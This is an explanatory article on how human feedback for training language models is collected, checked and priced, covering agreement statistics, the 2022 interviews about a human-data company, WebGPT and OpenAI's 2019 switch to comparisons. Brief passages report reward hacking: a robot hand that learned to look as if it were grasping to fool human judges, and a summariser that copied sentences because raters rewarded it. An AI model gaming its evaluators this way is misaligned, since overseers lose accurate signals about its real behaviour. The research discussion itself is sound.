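# How researchers value and price better human feedback for training AI models

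## What human feedback data is and how its quality and price are measured

Human feedback data consists of recorded human judgements of model outputs, such as which of two chatbot answers a person prefers or how many points out of five an answer deserves. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, pay for these judgements and use them to train and test the models. Research papers call the people who make the judgements labelers, annotators or crowdworkers, and the term "rater" covers all three.

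The best-known use of human feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer trains one model, the reward model, to predict what raters will prefer, and then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Casper, Davies and colleagues point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that the method relies on people usually being able to recognise good behaviour more easily than they can demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Because the finished model depends on the raters, developers care how good their judgements are and what better ones would be worth.

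### From one judgement to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example item. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Answer A acknowledges the stress, then suggests a quick practice run and some rest. Answer B tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. *Preference Data*, Lambert's book chapter on collecting judgements, describes the usual five-point scale, which runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which forces a choice because an even number of points has no middle. Its researchers then reduced the ratings to A or B before training the reward model, which discarded the strength of each preference.

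A numerical rating of the same item asks how good each answer is on a fixed scale.

| Format | What the rater records | What the developer can train on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise comparison | "A slightly better" | A chosen, B rejected |
| Numerical rating, 1 to 5 | A: 4, B: 3 | Two scores, or a pair with A chosen |

The ratings show that this rater thought both answers were decent, which the comparison does not. But a stricter rater with the same preference might have given 3 and 2. Developers mostly collect comparisons, chiefly because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. Both answers can be wrong, in which case the comparison still shows which one the rater thought was less bad.

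The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores.

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1. Since 1/(1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters would choose A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%, so a reward model's score can be interpreted only by comparing it with another score for the same prompt.

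Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give the raters' actual choices the highest possible probability. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the model gave A a probability of 0.73, so the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The resulting correction to the score difference is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A judgement that contradicts the model here therefore produces a correction almost three times as large as one that confirms it. The larger correction is useful if the rater noticed something real, but unwelcome if the rater was tired and clicked the wrong button.

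Comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another, so they can mislead a reward model even when raters always choose the answer they value more. Casper and colleagues imagine that raters always value type A answers at 1. They value type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook what is good about the answer. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them will score A higher.

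In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the original model, because without one language models often drift into nonsense that scores well. No rater checks the answers at this stage, so any mistakes the reward model learned from its few thousand or few hundred thousand judgements affect everything the language model writes. Developers therefore go back to raters as the model changes. Lambert notes that comparisons work best when the answers come from the current family of models, so older comparisons become somewhat less useful.

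### Whether the judgements can be relied on

The commonest check is inter-rater agreement: how often different raters give the same judgement on the same item. Raw agreement flatters the raters, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

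Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs and agree on 70, and each prefers the first output half the time. By chance, both would pick the first output on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both the second on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest thinking about disagreements, which makes kappa easier to understand. These raters disagreed on 30 pairs, 40% fewer than the 50 expected by chance.

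The correction depends heavily on how often each rater picks each option. If both raters had preferred the first output 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 70 agreements would give a kappa of only 0.06. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use stated preferences, two people checked whether 200 pairs of test items were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was exactly 0. A reader needs both the agreement rate and kappa, because a kappa of 0 doesn't show that the two were guessing when there were almost no rejections to agree or disagree about.

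Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from early RLHF papers, some between raters and some between raters and researchers. These rates correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.26 to 0.54 if both sides of the comparison were chosen about equally often.

Numerical ratings need a different statistic, because 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can account for the size of a disagreement, on five-point ratings of how similar two outputs were in meaning. Alpha was 0.329, which sounds poor, even though two raters' scores were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time. A data vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count of 22 published agreement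 measures and reports that it is usually unclear which to use or what value counts as good.

Researchers also assess raters individually. Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same judgement when shown the same item again later. Accuracy on gold questions is how often a rater gives the answer that researchers have already agreed is correct.

Raters often contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The samples are small (the second figure is 17 out of 29), but because of this gap the researchers fit and tested their reward model only on the clear preferences. Some disagreement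 between raters may also come from this inconsistency rather than from different tastes. Two people with identical tastes, each this inconsistent, would agree with each other only about 68% of the time. Few papers report how consistent raters are with themselves. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 did.

Gold questions come closest to testing correctness, but they depend on the accuracy of their reference answers. If the gold items don't resemble the rest of the data, raters can pass the test and still do badly on the real work.

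Raters can agree and still be wrong, because they may all misread the instructions in the same way or lack the same piece of information. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping, so the judges could all have agreed and been wrong. A single rater can also be consistent but wrong, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that developers should find out what a judgement means before working out how to combine it with others. In the paper's own analysis, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority view on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts,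 though this doesn't show that the remaining raters were right.

Low agreement between raters has several possible causes, which call for spending money on different things. Harvey and colleagues distinguish careless errors, unclear instructions, items that contain too little information for anyone to judge, and honest differences of opinion. Training or replacing raters helps with carelessness but not with unclear instructions, which the developer has to rewrite. Hiring a more expensive expert to follow unclear instructions mostly raises the price, because the expert is likely to misunderstand them too.

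### Value, willingness to pay and price

Whether better data is "worth it" can mean three different things, and people who discuss the subject slide between them easily.

The value of better feedback data is how much it improves the trained model. The clean way to measure this is to train two models that differ only in their data and compare the results. The improvement is measured in units such as the share of head-to-head comparisons the new model wins against the old one, and converting it to dollars requires a judgement about what the improvement earns or prevents. The value also depends on the buyer. Lambert describes teams new to RLHF that buy comparison data before they have the software and experience to get much out of it; the same data would be more useful to an experienced team.

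Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay. A researcher can state it in an interview, where exaggeration has no consequences. A company's purchase shows only that it was willing to pay at least the price.

The market price is what a seller charges, and it depends as much on the supply of raters as on how much their judgements improve a model. Vendors also have sales practices that are unrelated to the quality of the judgements. Lambert reports that they often discount the first batches to win a customer, and that they put large or well-known buyers first when raters are scarce.

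Suppose a developer buys comparisons at $2 each but would have paid up to $5 each. The price is $2 and the willingness to pay is $5. If a training run later shows that the comparisons did not improve the model, their value to that developer was zero, but the price and willingness to pay are unchanged. This scenario is plausible, since Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

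Prices are also hard to compare because sellers quote them in different units. A buyer may pay per judgement, per hour of a rater's time, or per task, which can be anything from a single comparison to a long conversation with several judgements. The unit can affect how fast raters work. Casper and colleagues note that payment per example rewards raters who hurry. A buyer who pays by the hour risks paying for slow work.

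The study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allows a rough conversion. It paid people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, $14 an hour for a session of about half an hour, or $7 a session. After discarding incomplete and suspect answers, the researchers had 821 judgements from 87 people. That works out at a little over 70 cents for each judgement kept. Only 291 of them were clear enough for the researchers to use in fitting and testing their reward model, which brings the figure to about $2.10. Both are low estimates, since they leave out platform fees and anyone whose answers the researchers threw away entirely. (They are also not a pure price for judging, because participants spent part of the session assembling a profile of themselves.)

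Even a careful price per label leaves out much of what a developer spends. Someone has to write instructions that cover corner cases and priorities, screen and train raters, read samples of their work and settle disputed items. Lambert describes a typical purchase in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches while both sides work out what they want. During those weeks, the buyer's engineers must test each delivery, send back corrections and keep models running for raters to judge. Lambert considers a contract of roughly $500,000 small. Experts raise the bill further, and seven of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that limited money or time kept them from using experts regularly.

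In a hypothetical but plausible example, a buyer pays $2 each for 10,000 comparisons, or $20,000 in total, and spends another $15,000 on instructions, screening and staff time. If 2,000 of the comparisons are unusable, each of the remaining 8,000 has cost about $4.40. With the same $15,000 in overheads and the same rate of waste, an order ten times as large would cost about $2.70 per usable comparison. The quoted price per label therefore understates the actual cost most for small buyers.

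## The 2022 interviews in which a researcher offered three times the current price

In the summer of 2022, two recent graduates, L Rudolf L and Matt Putz, were deciding whether to found a company that would supply human feedback data to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. They talked to about 15 of these researchers, one of whom said their own team would pay about three times its current spending for much better feedback. L and Putz decided against founding the company and explained their decision that September in *Why We're Not Founding a Human-Data-for-Alignment Org*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good.

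### The proposal behind the interviews

L Rudolf L and Putz were testing an idea that others had already proposed. In March 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker, announced the winners of a project ideas competition with close to 1,000 entries. One winner, alignment researcher Beth Barnes, wanted "a human data startup that prioritizes data quality over financial cost".

Barnes had harder tasks in mind than choosing between two chatbot answers. She wrote that most proposals for aligning advanced AI need people for tasks such as judging the quality of a critique of an argument, breaking a difficult question into easier ones, or examining the output of tools for inspecting a model's internals. Some research teams were managing their own contractors because existing suppliers, such as Surge AI and Scale AI, didn't fully meet their needs. A competent company could follow complicated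 instructions, return data quickly and save top researchers a lot of time.

She also expected the market to grow, because developers who spend more on computing power for each training run should become more willing to pay for the data that goes into it, and because more capable models need more sophisticated data to improve. She hoped that if good human data were easier to collect, developers might improve their products by making them better aligned instead of by using more computing power.

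Marc-Everin Carauleanu won with a similar proposal, for an organisation that would provide training data for any promising alignment project. The Future Fund expected to list only one of the two ideas or a mixture of both. In the announcement, the organisers said they preferred ideas with a clear explanation of why the market had failed, and that they had received many proposals for services that ordinary businesses seemed best placed to provide. Barnes gave such an explanation, but it depended on how good Surge and its competitors were.

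### Asking researchers what they had already done

The interviewers followed the usual advice for startup founders, which is to find out whether customers have a pressing problem before building anything. They looked for concrete behaviour and gave less weight to general praise for the idea.

It is more informative to ask researchers how they collected their last dataset, what it cost, and what happened when the labels were bad than to ask, "Would you use a service with better raters?" They are likely to say yes to the second question because it doesn't mention a price and most people are polite about a stranger's business plan. One researcher may have spent three weeks rewriting the instructions after getting bad labels, while another may have trained on the data anyway. Both might sound equally enthusiastic about better data, but only the first has shown that bad data is a problem worth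 spending something to fix.

L Rudolf L and Putz chose most of their interviewees from people whose work needed human data. A sample of about 15 such people is too small and too skewed towards likely customers to show what share of all alignment researchers wants better data. But the skew makes it useful for testing whether the company should exist, because if the people with the most obvious need for the service don't want to buy it, a broader group is unlikely to be keener.

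### What three times the current spending could mean

The researcher who gave the threefold figure worked on a team that collected pairwise comparisons. The team would have preferred ratings from 1 to 10 but didn't trust its raters enough. (OpenAI had switched from 1-to-10 ratings to comparisons in 2019.) The researcher said the team would pay about three times as much for much higher-quality feedback. Several other interviewees said vaguely similar things, but less strongly.

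The offer was one researcher's non-binding statement of intent. It was also the strongest such statement in the interviews, so it is a poor guide to what a typical interviewee would have paid.

The current spending is also missing, and a small budget is easy to triple. A team that spends $10,000 a year on raters would be promising another $20,000, which a research group might find without much discussion, but a team that spends $1 million would need someone to approve another $2 million. Tripling the spending also triples the price only if the team keeps buying the same number of judgements. If better data let it manage with half as many, three times the spending would cover six times the price per judgement.

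Most importantly, "much higher quality" is undefined, and whether the offer makes sense depends on how much better the raters are. Suppose the team's present raters pick the better output 70% of the time. For three times the money, the team could have three of them judge every pair and go with the majority, which would be right about 78% of the time if the raters make their mistakes independently. A rater who charges three times as much therefore has to be right more than 78% of the time to beat the present raters. One who is right 75% of the time would be a bad buy, but one who is right 90% of the time would be a bargain, because matching that accuracy would take nine of the present raters voting together.

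The researcher had not yet used Surge AI, the supplier that other interviewees praised. The offer of three times the current price was for feedback much better than what the team was getting at the time, and some of that improvement may already have been on sale. If Surge had been good enough at one and a half times the current price, the team would have paid that, even if it was willing to pay more, and a new company quoting three times would have lost the sale. Even a sincere answer could therefore be useless for forecasting what a new supplier could charge.

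### Where the time went on WebGPT

Several of the researchers' difficulties might have remained even with a bigger budget for raters. According to the interviews, data collection took about 60% of the team's effort on WebGPT, an OpenAI project that trained the language model GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. That figure is presumably an estimate, but the project's published account makes it easy to believe.

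For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons. In each demonstration, a person answered a question using a simplified browser with nearly the same commands as the model had. Each comparison was between two answers with their references. The team started with freelancers from Upwork, a general marketplace for contract work, and went to Surge when it needed more data. Ten people from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the total, and 46 from Surge supplied about three quarters. The five most productive contractors did about half of the work.

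A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. In total, that is roughly 5,100 hours of contractors' time, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, and this labour is the part that a developer can simply buy.

The researchers had to do the rest. They built one interface for demonstrations and another for comparisons, and they gave contractors a video and a detailed instruction document for each task. They gave every candidate a paid trial of a few hours and checked the work by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had all the raters do the same ones, to see how often the raters agreed with them. At the average pace, 100 comparisons take nearly 17 hours. Three times during the project, they surveyed the contractors on whether the instructions were clear, the work was tolerable and the pay was fair.

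Nakano and colleagues gave raters a step-by-step procedure for comparing two answers. A rater going through the full procedure first considered whether the question made sense, then read an answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater compared the two on several criteria and gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, the researchers required all the steps on only 10% of comparisons and made everything before the final verdict optional on the others.

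They then trained the reward model on the final verdict alone, and even merged "much better" with "better". When they tried using some of the other information, the reward model did not become significantly more accurate. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the paper's authors, called this a "frustrating finding" in an interview with the podcast TalkRL. His team had seen the same thing on other projects. He said a rater might spend half an hour on a comparison, and the developer would use one bit of information from it, which answer won.

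The WebGPT result is relevant to the researcher who wished for ratings from 1 to 10. Raters can supply much more detail than a choice between A and B, but a developer who pays for that detail may gain nothing from it. The careful procedure, which the team designed to reduce noise, may still have improved the final verdicts by making raters look at the references first. The comparison of training methods doesn't isolate that effect.

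After all this work, the raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time, with half credit where only one of the two had called a tie. This level of agreement is towards the upper end of the rates from early RLHF papers and corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.5. The raters disagreed with the researchers about as often as they disagreed among themselves, which would be surprising if the researchers had a clear standard that the raters kept missing. More skilled raters might have reached 85%. But the researchers may have agreed with each other only about three times in four, in which case paying more would not have raised agreement much.

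The comparisons were worth having. When the largest model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one, people preferred that answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Part of the gain comes from the extra computing power used to write 64 answers, but the system couldn't have chosen among them without a reward model. The result measures what feedback of ordinary quality adds, not how much more the model would have improved if the raters had agreed with the researchers more often.

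Schulman thought that data quality often mattered more than the details of the training algorithm. He said it keeps taking up researchers' time because raters meet cases that the instructions don't cover, and researchers add a paragraph about each one until the manual becomes unwieldy. One remedy is to divide the work, as DeepMind did when it had raters for its Sparrow chatbot look at one aspect of an answer at a time. Nakano and colleagues liked simpler tasks but did not think theirs would be easy to split up.

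The other interviews supported this. On one project, getting the quality right took a month of preparation. OpenAI staff told L Rudolf L and Putz that further gains would require more of the staff's own time. An outside supplier can find better raters and check their work, but it can't easily decide what a researcher means by a "useful" answer when usefulness and accuracy conflict, and often the researcher doesn't know either until the first few hundred judgements come back.

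### When a tripled price pays for itself

If researchers' time costs more than labels, paying more for labels can save money. Suppose a project spends $100,000 on labels and $300,000 on staff who write instructions, check the raters and repair the data. A supplier offers to do much of that staff work if the project pays three times the current price for labels. The labels would cost $200,000 more, so the project would break even if the supplier cut staff time by two thirds.

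| | Labels | Staff time on data | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present price | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Triple price, one third of staff time saved | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Triple price, two thirds of staff time saved | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Triple price, all staff time saved | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |

None of these rows includes any improvement in the trained model. A buyer who also expected the model to improve could accept a smaller saving. So could a buyer who valued a month of a good researcher's time at more than a month's salary, as Barnes evidently did.

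The result depends heavily on the ratio of staff costs to label costs. If staff time costs $600,000, the supplier would need to save only a third of that to cover the extra $200,000. If it costs $150,000, even a supplier that did all of the staff's work would not save enough, and the buyer would need another reason to pay.

WebGPT gives some idea of a realistic ratio. At an assumed $20 an hour, the contractors' 5,100 hours would have cost about $103,000, before any fee to Surge or Upwork. If three researchers worked on the project for a year and each cost OpenAI $300,000, 60% of their time would have cost $540,000. Tripling the price of the labels would pay for itself if it saved about 38% of that. The salaries and the year are guesses, but they suggest that a team in that position could reasonably pay three times as much for the same labels if the labels required much less work from its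 researchers.

However, L Rudolf L and Putz had heard from OpenAI that better data would take more staff time, not less, which would raise the project's cost further. Suppose the staff in the first example pay triple for better raters and also spend a third more time with them. The total cost rises from $400,000 to $700,000, and only a better model can justify the difference.

### Why the company did not follow

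L Rudolf L and Putz concluded that existing services such as Surge already met the data needs that alignment teams wanted to outsource. Researchers did face delays and inconvenience over data, but Surge was already selling a way to find competent raters, and its customers liked it. Researchers also had trouble working out what to ask for, but they needed to stay involved in that work, and a new company would have struggled to do it for them.

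This doesn't fit well with one part of Barnes's proposal, which counted Surge among the suppliers that didn't fully meet researchers' needs. Surge may have improved, or more researchers may have tried it by the summer. Barnes may also have been thinking of harder work than most of the interviewees were buying, which her reply to the post makes plausible. She argued there that some oversight methods don't work unless the data reaches a certain quality, so researchers using those methods can't make up for poor judgements by collecting more.

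The voting example shows how this can happen. It assumed that every rater had a 70% chance of being right on every pair, so nine raters voting together could reach 90%. Suppose instead that raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the pairs, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the wrong answer is more persuasive. They are still right 70% of the time on average, but nine of them voting together reach only about 80%, because the vote is almost always right on the easy pairs and wrong even more often than a single rater on the hard ones. Adding more raters would not help. A single expert who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of pair provides accuracy that no number of the cheaper raters can match, and three times the usual rate would be a low price for a project that needs it.

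Several of the tasks on Barnes's list are like this. A person who can't follow an argument may be impressed by a confident but mistaken critique of it, and so may the next person. The problem is worse when tasks depend on one another, because a small difference in raters' accuracy on each judgement can then decide whether the method is usable. If a researcher divides a question into 20 smaller ones and needs all the answers to be right, raters who are right 95% of the time on each will get all 20 right only about 36% of the time. At 99%, they will do so about 82% of the time.

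Schulman drew a related distinction on TalkRL, though he was discussing reward models, not Barnes's proposal. He said that noise has to be below some threshold for a model to learn anything, but that below that threshold a large noisy dataset can be as good as a smaller clean one. He worried more about biases that raters share, such as a liking for long answers, which makes the model verbose. Extra data only reinforces such a bias. His remedy was easy to apply, since a developer can tell raters to reward brevity, but instructions help less when raters don't know enough to see what is wrong.

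The interviews and Barnes's argument are compatible. The interviews are decent evidence that researchers with ordinary needs in 2022 had little use for another supplier. They are weaker evidence about demand for methods that nobody could properly try until the data was good enough. An interviewer who looks for concrete past behaviour will tend to miss that demand, because a researcher who has shelved such a method has no recent purchases to describe. But a founder couldn't have learned what level of quality was needed from an argument that quality must reach some level, and would still have had to find customers ready to pay for data that reached it.

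WebGPT also suggests getting round the problem by making the judgement easier instead of hiring someone better at it. Its raters often knew nothing about the subject of a question, and Nakano and colleagues did not ask them to research it. The model had to quote its sources, and the raters checked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. Educated contractors could do this without special training in science or history. However, they were judging whether a claim was supported rather than whether it was true, and a claim with a respectable source can still be false.

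## OpenAI's 2019 change from 1-to-10 ratings to comparisons, and the experiments on the two formats

A developer can also make a judgement easier by asking which output is better instead of how good each one is. OpenAI made this change two years before WebGPT. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, on human judgements for four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid description, and the other two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The team bought the judgements from Scale AI and at first asked raters to score each output from 1 to 10. It switched to comparisons because it couldn't easily tell which raters were doing good work.

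### Why OpenAI dropped the ratings

Scale checked its raters with gold questions. A few trusted raters learned the task and judged a large number of examples. Scale hid the examples on which several of them agreed among its freelancers' tasks, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The checking was expensive. Ziegler and colleagues note that for a short training run, test questions and discarded work can easily outnumber the judgements that the developer uses.

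Such a test needs a clear way to mark an answer wrong, and a 1-to-10 rating doesn't provide one. If the trusted raters gave a summary 7 and a freelancer gives it 8, the freelancer may be careless or just slightly more generous. If Scale accepted any answer within one point, and most outputs deserved a 7 or an 8, someone who typed 7 every time without reading would pass nearly every test. The OpenAI team wrote that simple strategies like this could fool the filter once scores bunched on a few values.

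In the new format, raters saw four outputs and picked the best. A rater who always clicks the first option will match the gold answer only about 25% of the time, which is easy to spot. Raters also read the prompt once for all four outputs, which reduces the prompt-reading time per output. The reward model is fitted much as it is for pairs. The predicted chance that a rater picks an output is e^score for that output divided by the sum of e^score over all four. For example, an output that scores 1.5 should be picked about 48% of the time against three that score 0.5.

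To see how good the data was, two of the researchers answered 100 questions that five of Scale's raters had already answered.

| How often two people picked the same output | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The margins of error are two percentage points for pairs of raters and five for the pairs that include a researcher. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, apparently by mistake.)

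Researchers and raters agreed only slightly more often than chance. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, their agreement was about 0.25 for the continuations and 0.17 for the summaries, compared with roughly 0.5 between two researchers. Even the researchers, who had written the instructions, picked different outputs from each other almost four times in ten. All four outputs often came from the same model and were hard to tell apart.

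These noisy choices were good enough for the simpler tasks. The team trained models on 5,000 of them, and people preferred the trained models' continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The summary models were trained on up to 60,000 choices, but the results were worse. Raters agreed with one another on summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a standard of their own. The gap is not much larger than the margin of error, but the trained model's behaviour is also consistent with this explanation. It copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. They preferred the first three sentences of the post to the human-written summary 97% of the time.

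The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, and checking for copying is quick, so the researchers suspected that some raters did little more than check for it. Comparisons had made individual lazy raters easier to catch, but they didn't help with a shortcut that many raters took. The team concluded that data quality was probably what had limited its results.

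Ziegler and colleagues also suggested having raters describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction, instead of rating or comparing summaries. Two raters who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that each found a real one, and more agreement would make their work easier to check.

### The argument for comparisons

Suppose a strict rater scores three answers 6, 5 and 3, from best to worst, and a lenient rater scores the same answers 9, 8 and 7. If a developer gets the best answer's score from the strict rater and the worst answer's score from the lenient one, the worst answer will score higher, 7 to 6.

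The developer can try to correct for this by subtracting each rater's average, which works with these numbers. But estimating an average takes a fair number of ratings, and the method assumes that every rater saw equally good answers. Raters also space their scores differently: one uses the whole scale while another mostly stays between 6 and 9. Ziegler and colleagues found that two good raters often put outputs in nearly the same order but spaced their scores differently, with some randomness. Shifting or stretching the scores doesn't change comparisons as long as better answers still get higher scores, so the strict and the lenient rater both prefer A to B and B to C.

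Drift is harder to correct. The OpenAI team saw scores change during training, as the model's outputs changed and raters got used to them. For example, a typical output might earn a 6 in both the first and third weeks, even though the model has improved, because raters have come to expect more. A reward model fitted to both weeks will learn that the later outputs are no better than the early ones. Subtracting each week's average would not help, because it removes the real improvement along with the drift. A rater who sees an old and a new output side by side can pick the new one.

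Comparisons capture less detail than ratings. Detail can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A 10-point rating can carry up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while a two-way choice can carry at most 1 and a choice among four at most 2. A rater who has read both outputs in a pair could instead have rated each one, giving up to 6.6 bits for the same reading.

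Real ratings carry much less information than the 3.3-bit maximum for a 1-to-10 scale. If raters give a 7 to 40% of outputs, an 8 to another 40%, and spread the other 20% evenly over the remaining eight scores, the limit falls to about 2.1 bits. Some of that information reflects the rater's mood rather than the output. In OpenAI's early experiments, people asked for a number struggled to make consistent fine distinctions, and tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful.

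One objection is that the developer could ask one rater to score both outputs and then see which score is higher. The rater's strictness would cancel out, there would be little time for drift, and the developer would still know the margin. Since scores can always be turned into comparisons but not the other way round, scores could seemingly never be worse.

### Scores turned into comparisons, and comparisons made directly

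Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this objection on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They set seven tasks, each for 100 workers, and randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or make comparisons. They then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher number, and counted the errors in both groups. A tie counted as half an error.

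| Task | Error, compared directly | Error, scores turned into comparisons | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
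| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with one another.

Direct comparisons had fewer errors on every task. People compare two things directly rather than by giving each a number in their heads and subtracting. Someone may know which of two pairs of cities is farther apart without knowing either distance in kilometres.

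The two tasks most like judging chatbot answers, relevance and taglines, had gaps of only five and two percentage points. Each comparison covered two items, so the people comparing presumably gave about half as many answers, which would explain some of the time they saved. If so, a single comparison took longer than a single score for taglines, relevance and circles, and was much quicker only for spelling and distances.

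### How much noise a score can have

Comparisons produce fewer errors per judgement, but a score carries more detail, so either format could be better overall. Shah and colleagues worked out how accurately a developer could estimate the quality of d items from n judgements in each format. In their model, a score equals the item's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ_s. In a comparison, the rater sees the true difference in quality between two items plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c, and picks whichever item looks better.

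With scores, each item gets n/d of them. Averaging divides the variance of the error by that number, so the mean squared error per item is

error from scores = d × σ_s² / n

For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, they could prove only that the error of the best method lies between two limits:

0.0008 × κ × d × σ_c² / n ≤ error from comparisons ≤ (5 / κ²) × d × σ_c² / n

Here κ (not Cohen's kappa) is at most 1/4 and gets smaller as the possible differences in quality grow relative to the noise. All three expressions contain d/n, so doubling the number of judgements halves the error from scores and both limits for comparisons. The better format therefore depends on the noise in each judgement, not on the number of judgements ordered.

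The limits are too far apart to show which format is better in most real cases. Comparisons are guaranteed to be better only if scores are at least nine times as noisy, and scores are guaranteed to be better only if they have less than about one seventieth of the noise of comparisons.

By a standard approximation, knowing only which of two nearly equal items looked better preserves 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in a direct measurement of their difference. With many items and every pair compared equally often, comparisons then give a smaller error per judgement than scores if σ_c is below about 1.13 × σ_s. A rater who scored each item separately and subtracted would have a σ_c of about 1.41 × σ_s, since the errors in both scores contribute, so comparisons would give the larger error. For comparisons to give the smaller error, seeing two items side by side must remove at least 20% of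 the noise that subtraction would leave. If a comparison costs as much as two scores, because the rater has to read two outputs, that figure rises to about 44%.

The Mechanical Turk results help show whether this is realistic. If all pairs in a task were equally far apart, the error rates would imply that direct comparison removed about 41% of the noise for circles, 15% for ages and 89% for distances between cities. Comparisons would clearly be the right choice for distances and the wrong one for ages. For circles, the choice would depend on how much a comparison costs.

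Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extended the result to a wider family of models, including the Bradley-Terry formula used for reward models. Errors in the two formats again shrink at the same rate, apart from constant factors. This supports the 2014 paper's advice to collect a few judgements in both formats on items with known answers and measure the noise before choosing a format. If the model is right, the format that does better in a small trial will also do better in a large order.

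The model leaves out strict raters and drift, which would hurt scores but not comparisons. It also leaves out biases that raters share, such as the preference for copied sentences, which would hurt both. Unlike scores, comparisons can rank all the items only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If raters compare only A with B and C with D, repeating those comparisons won't show whether A is better than C.

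### Two experiments on judging what models produce

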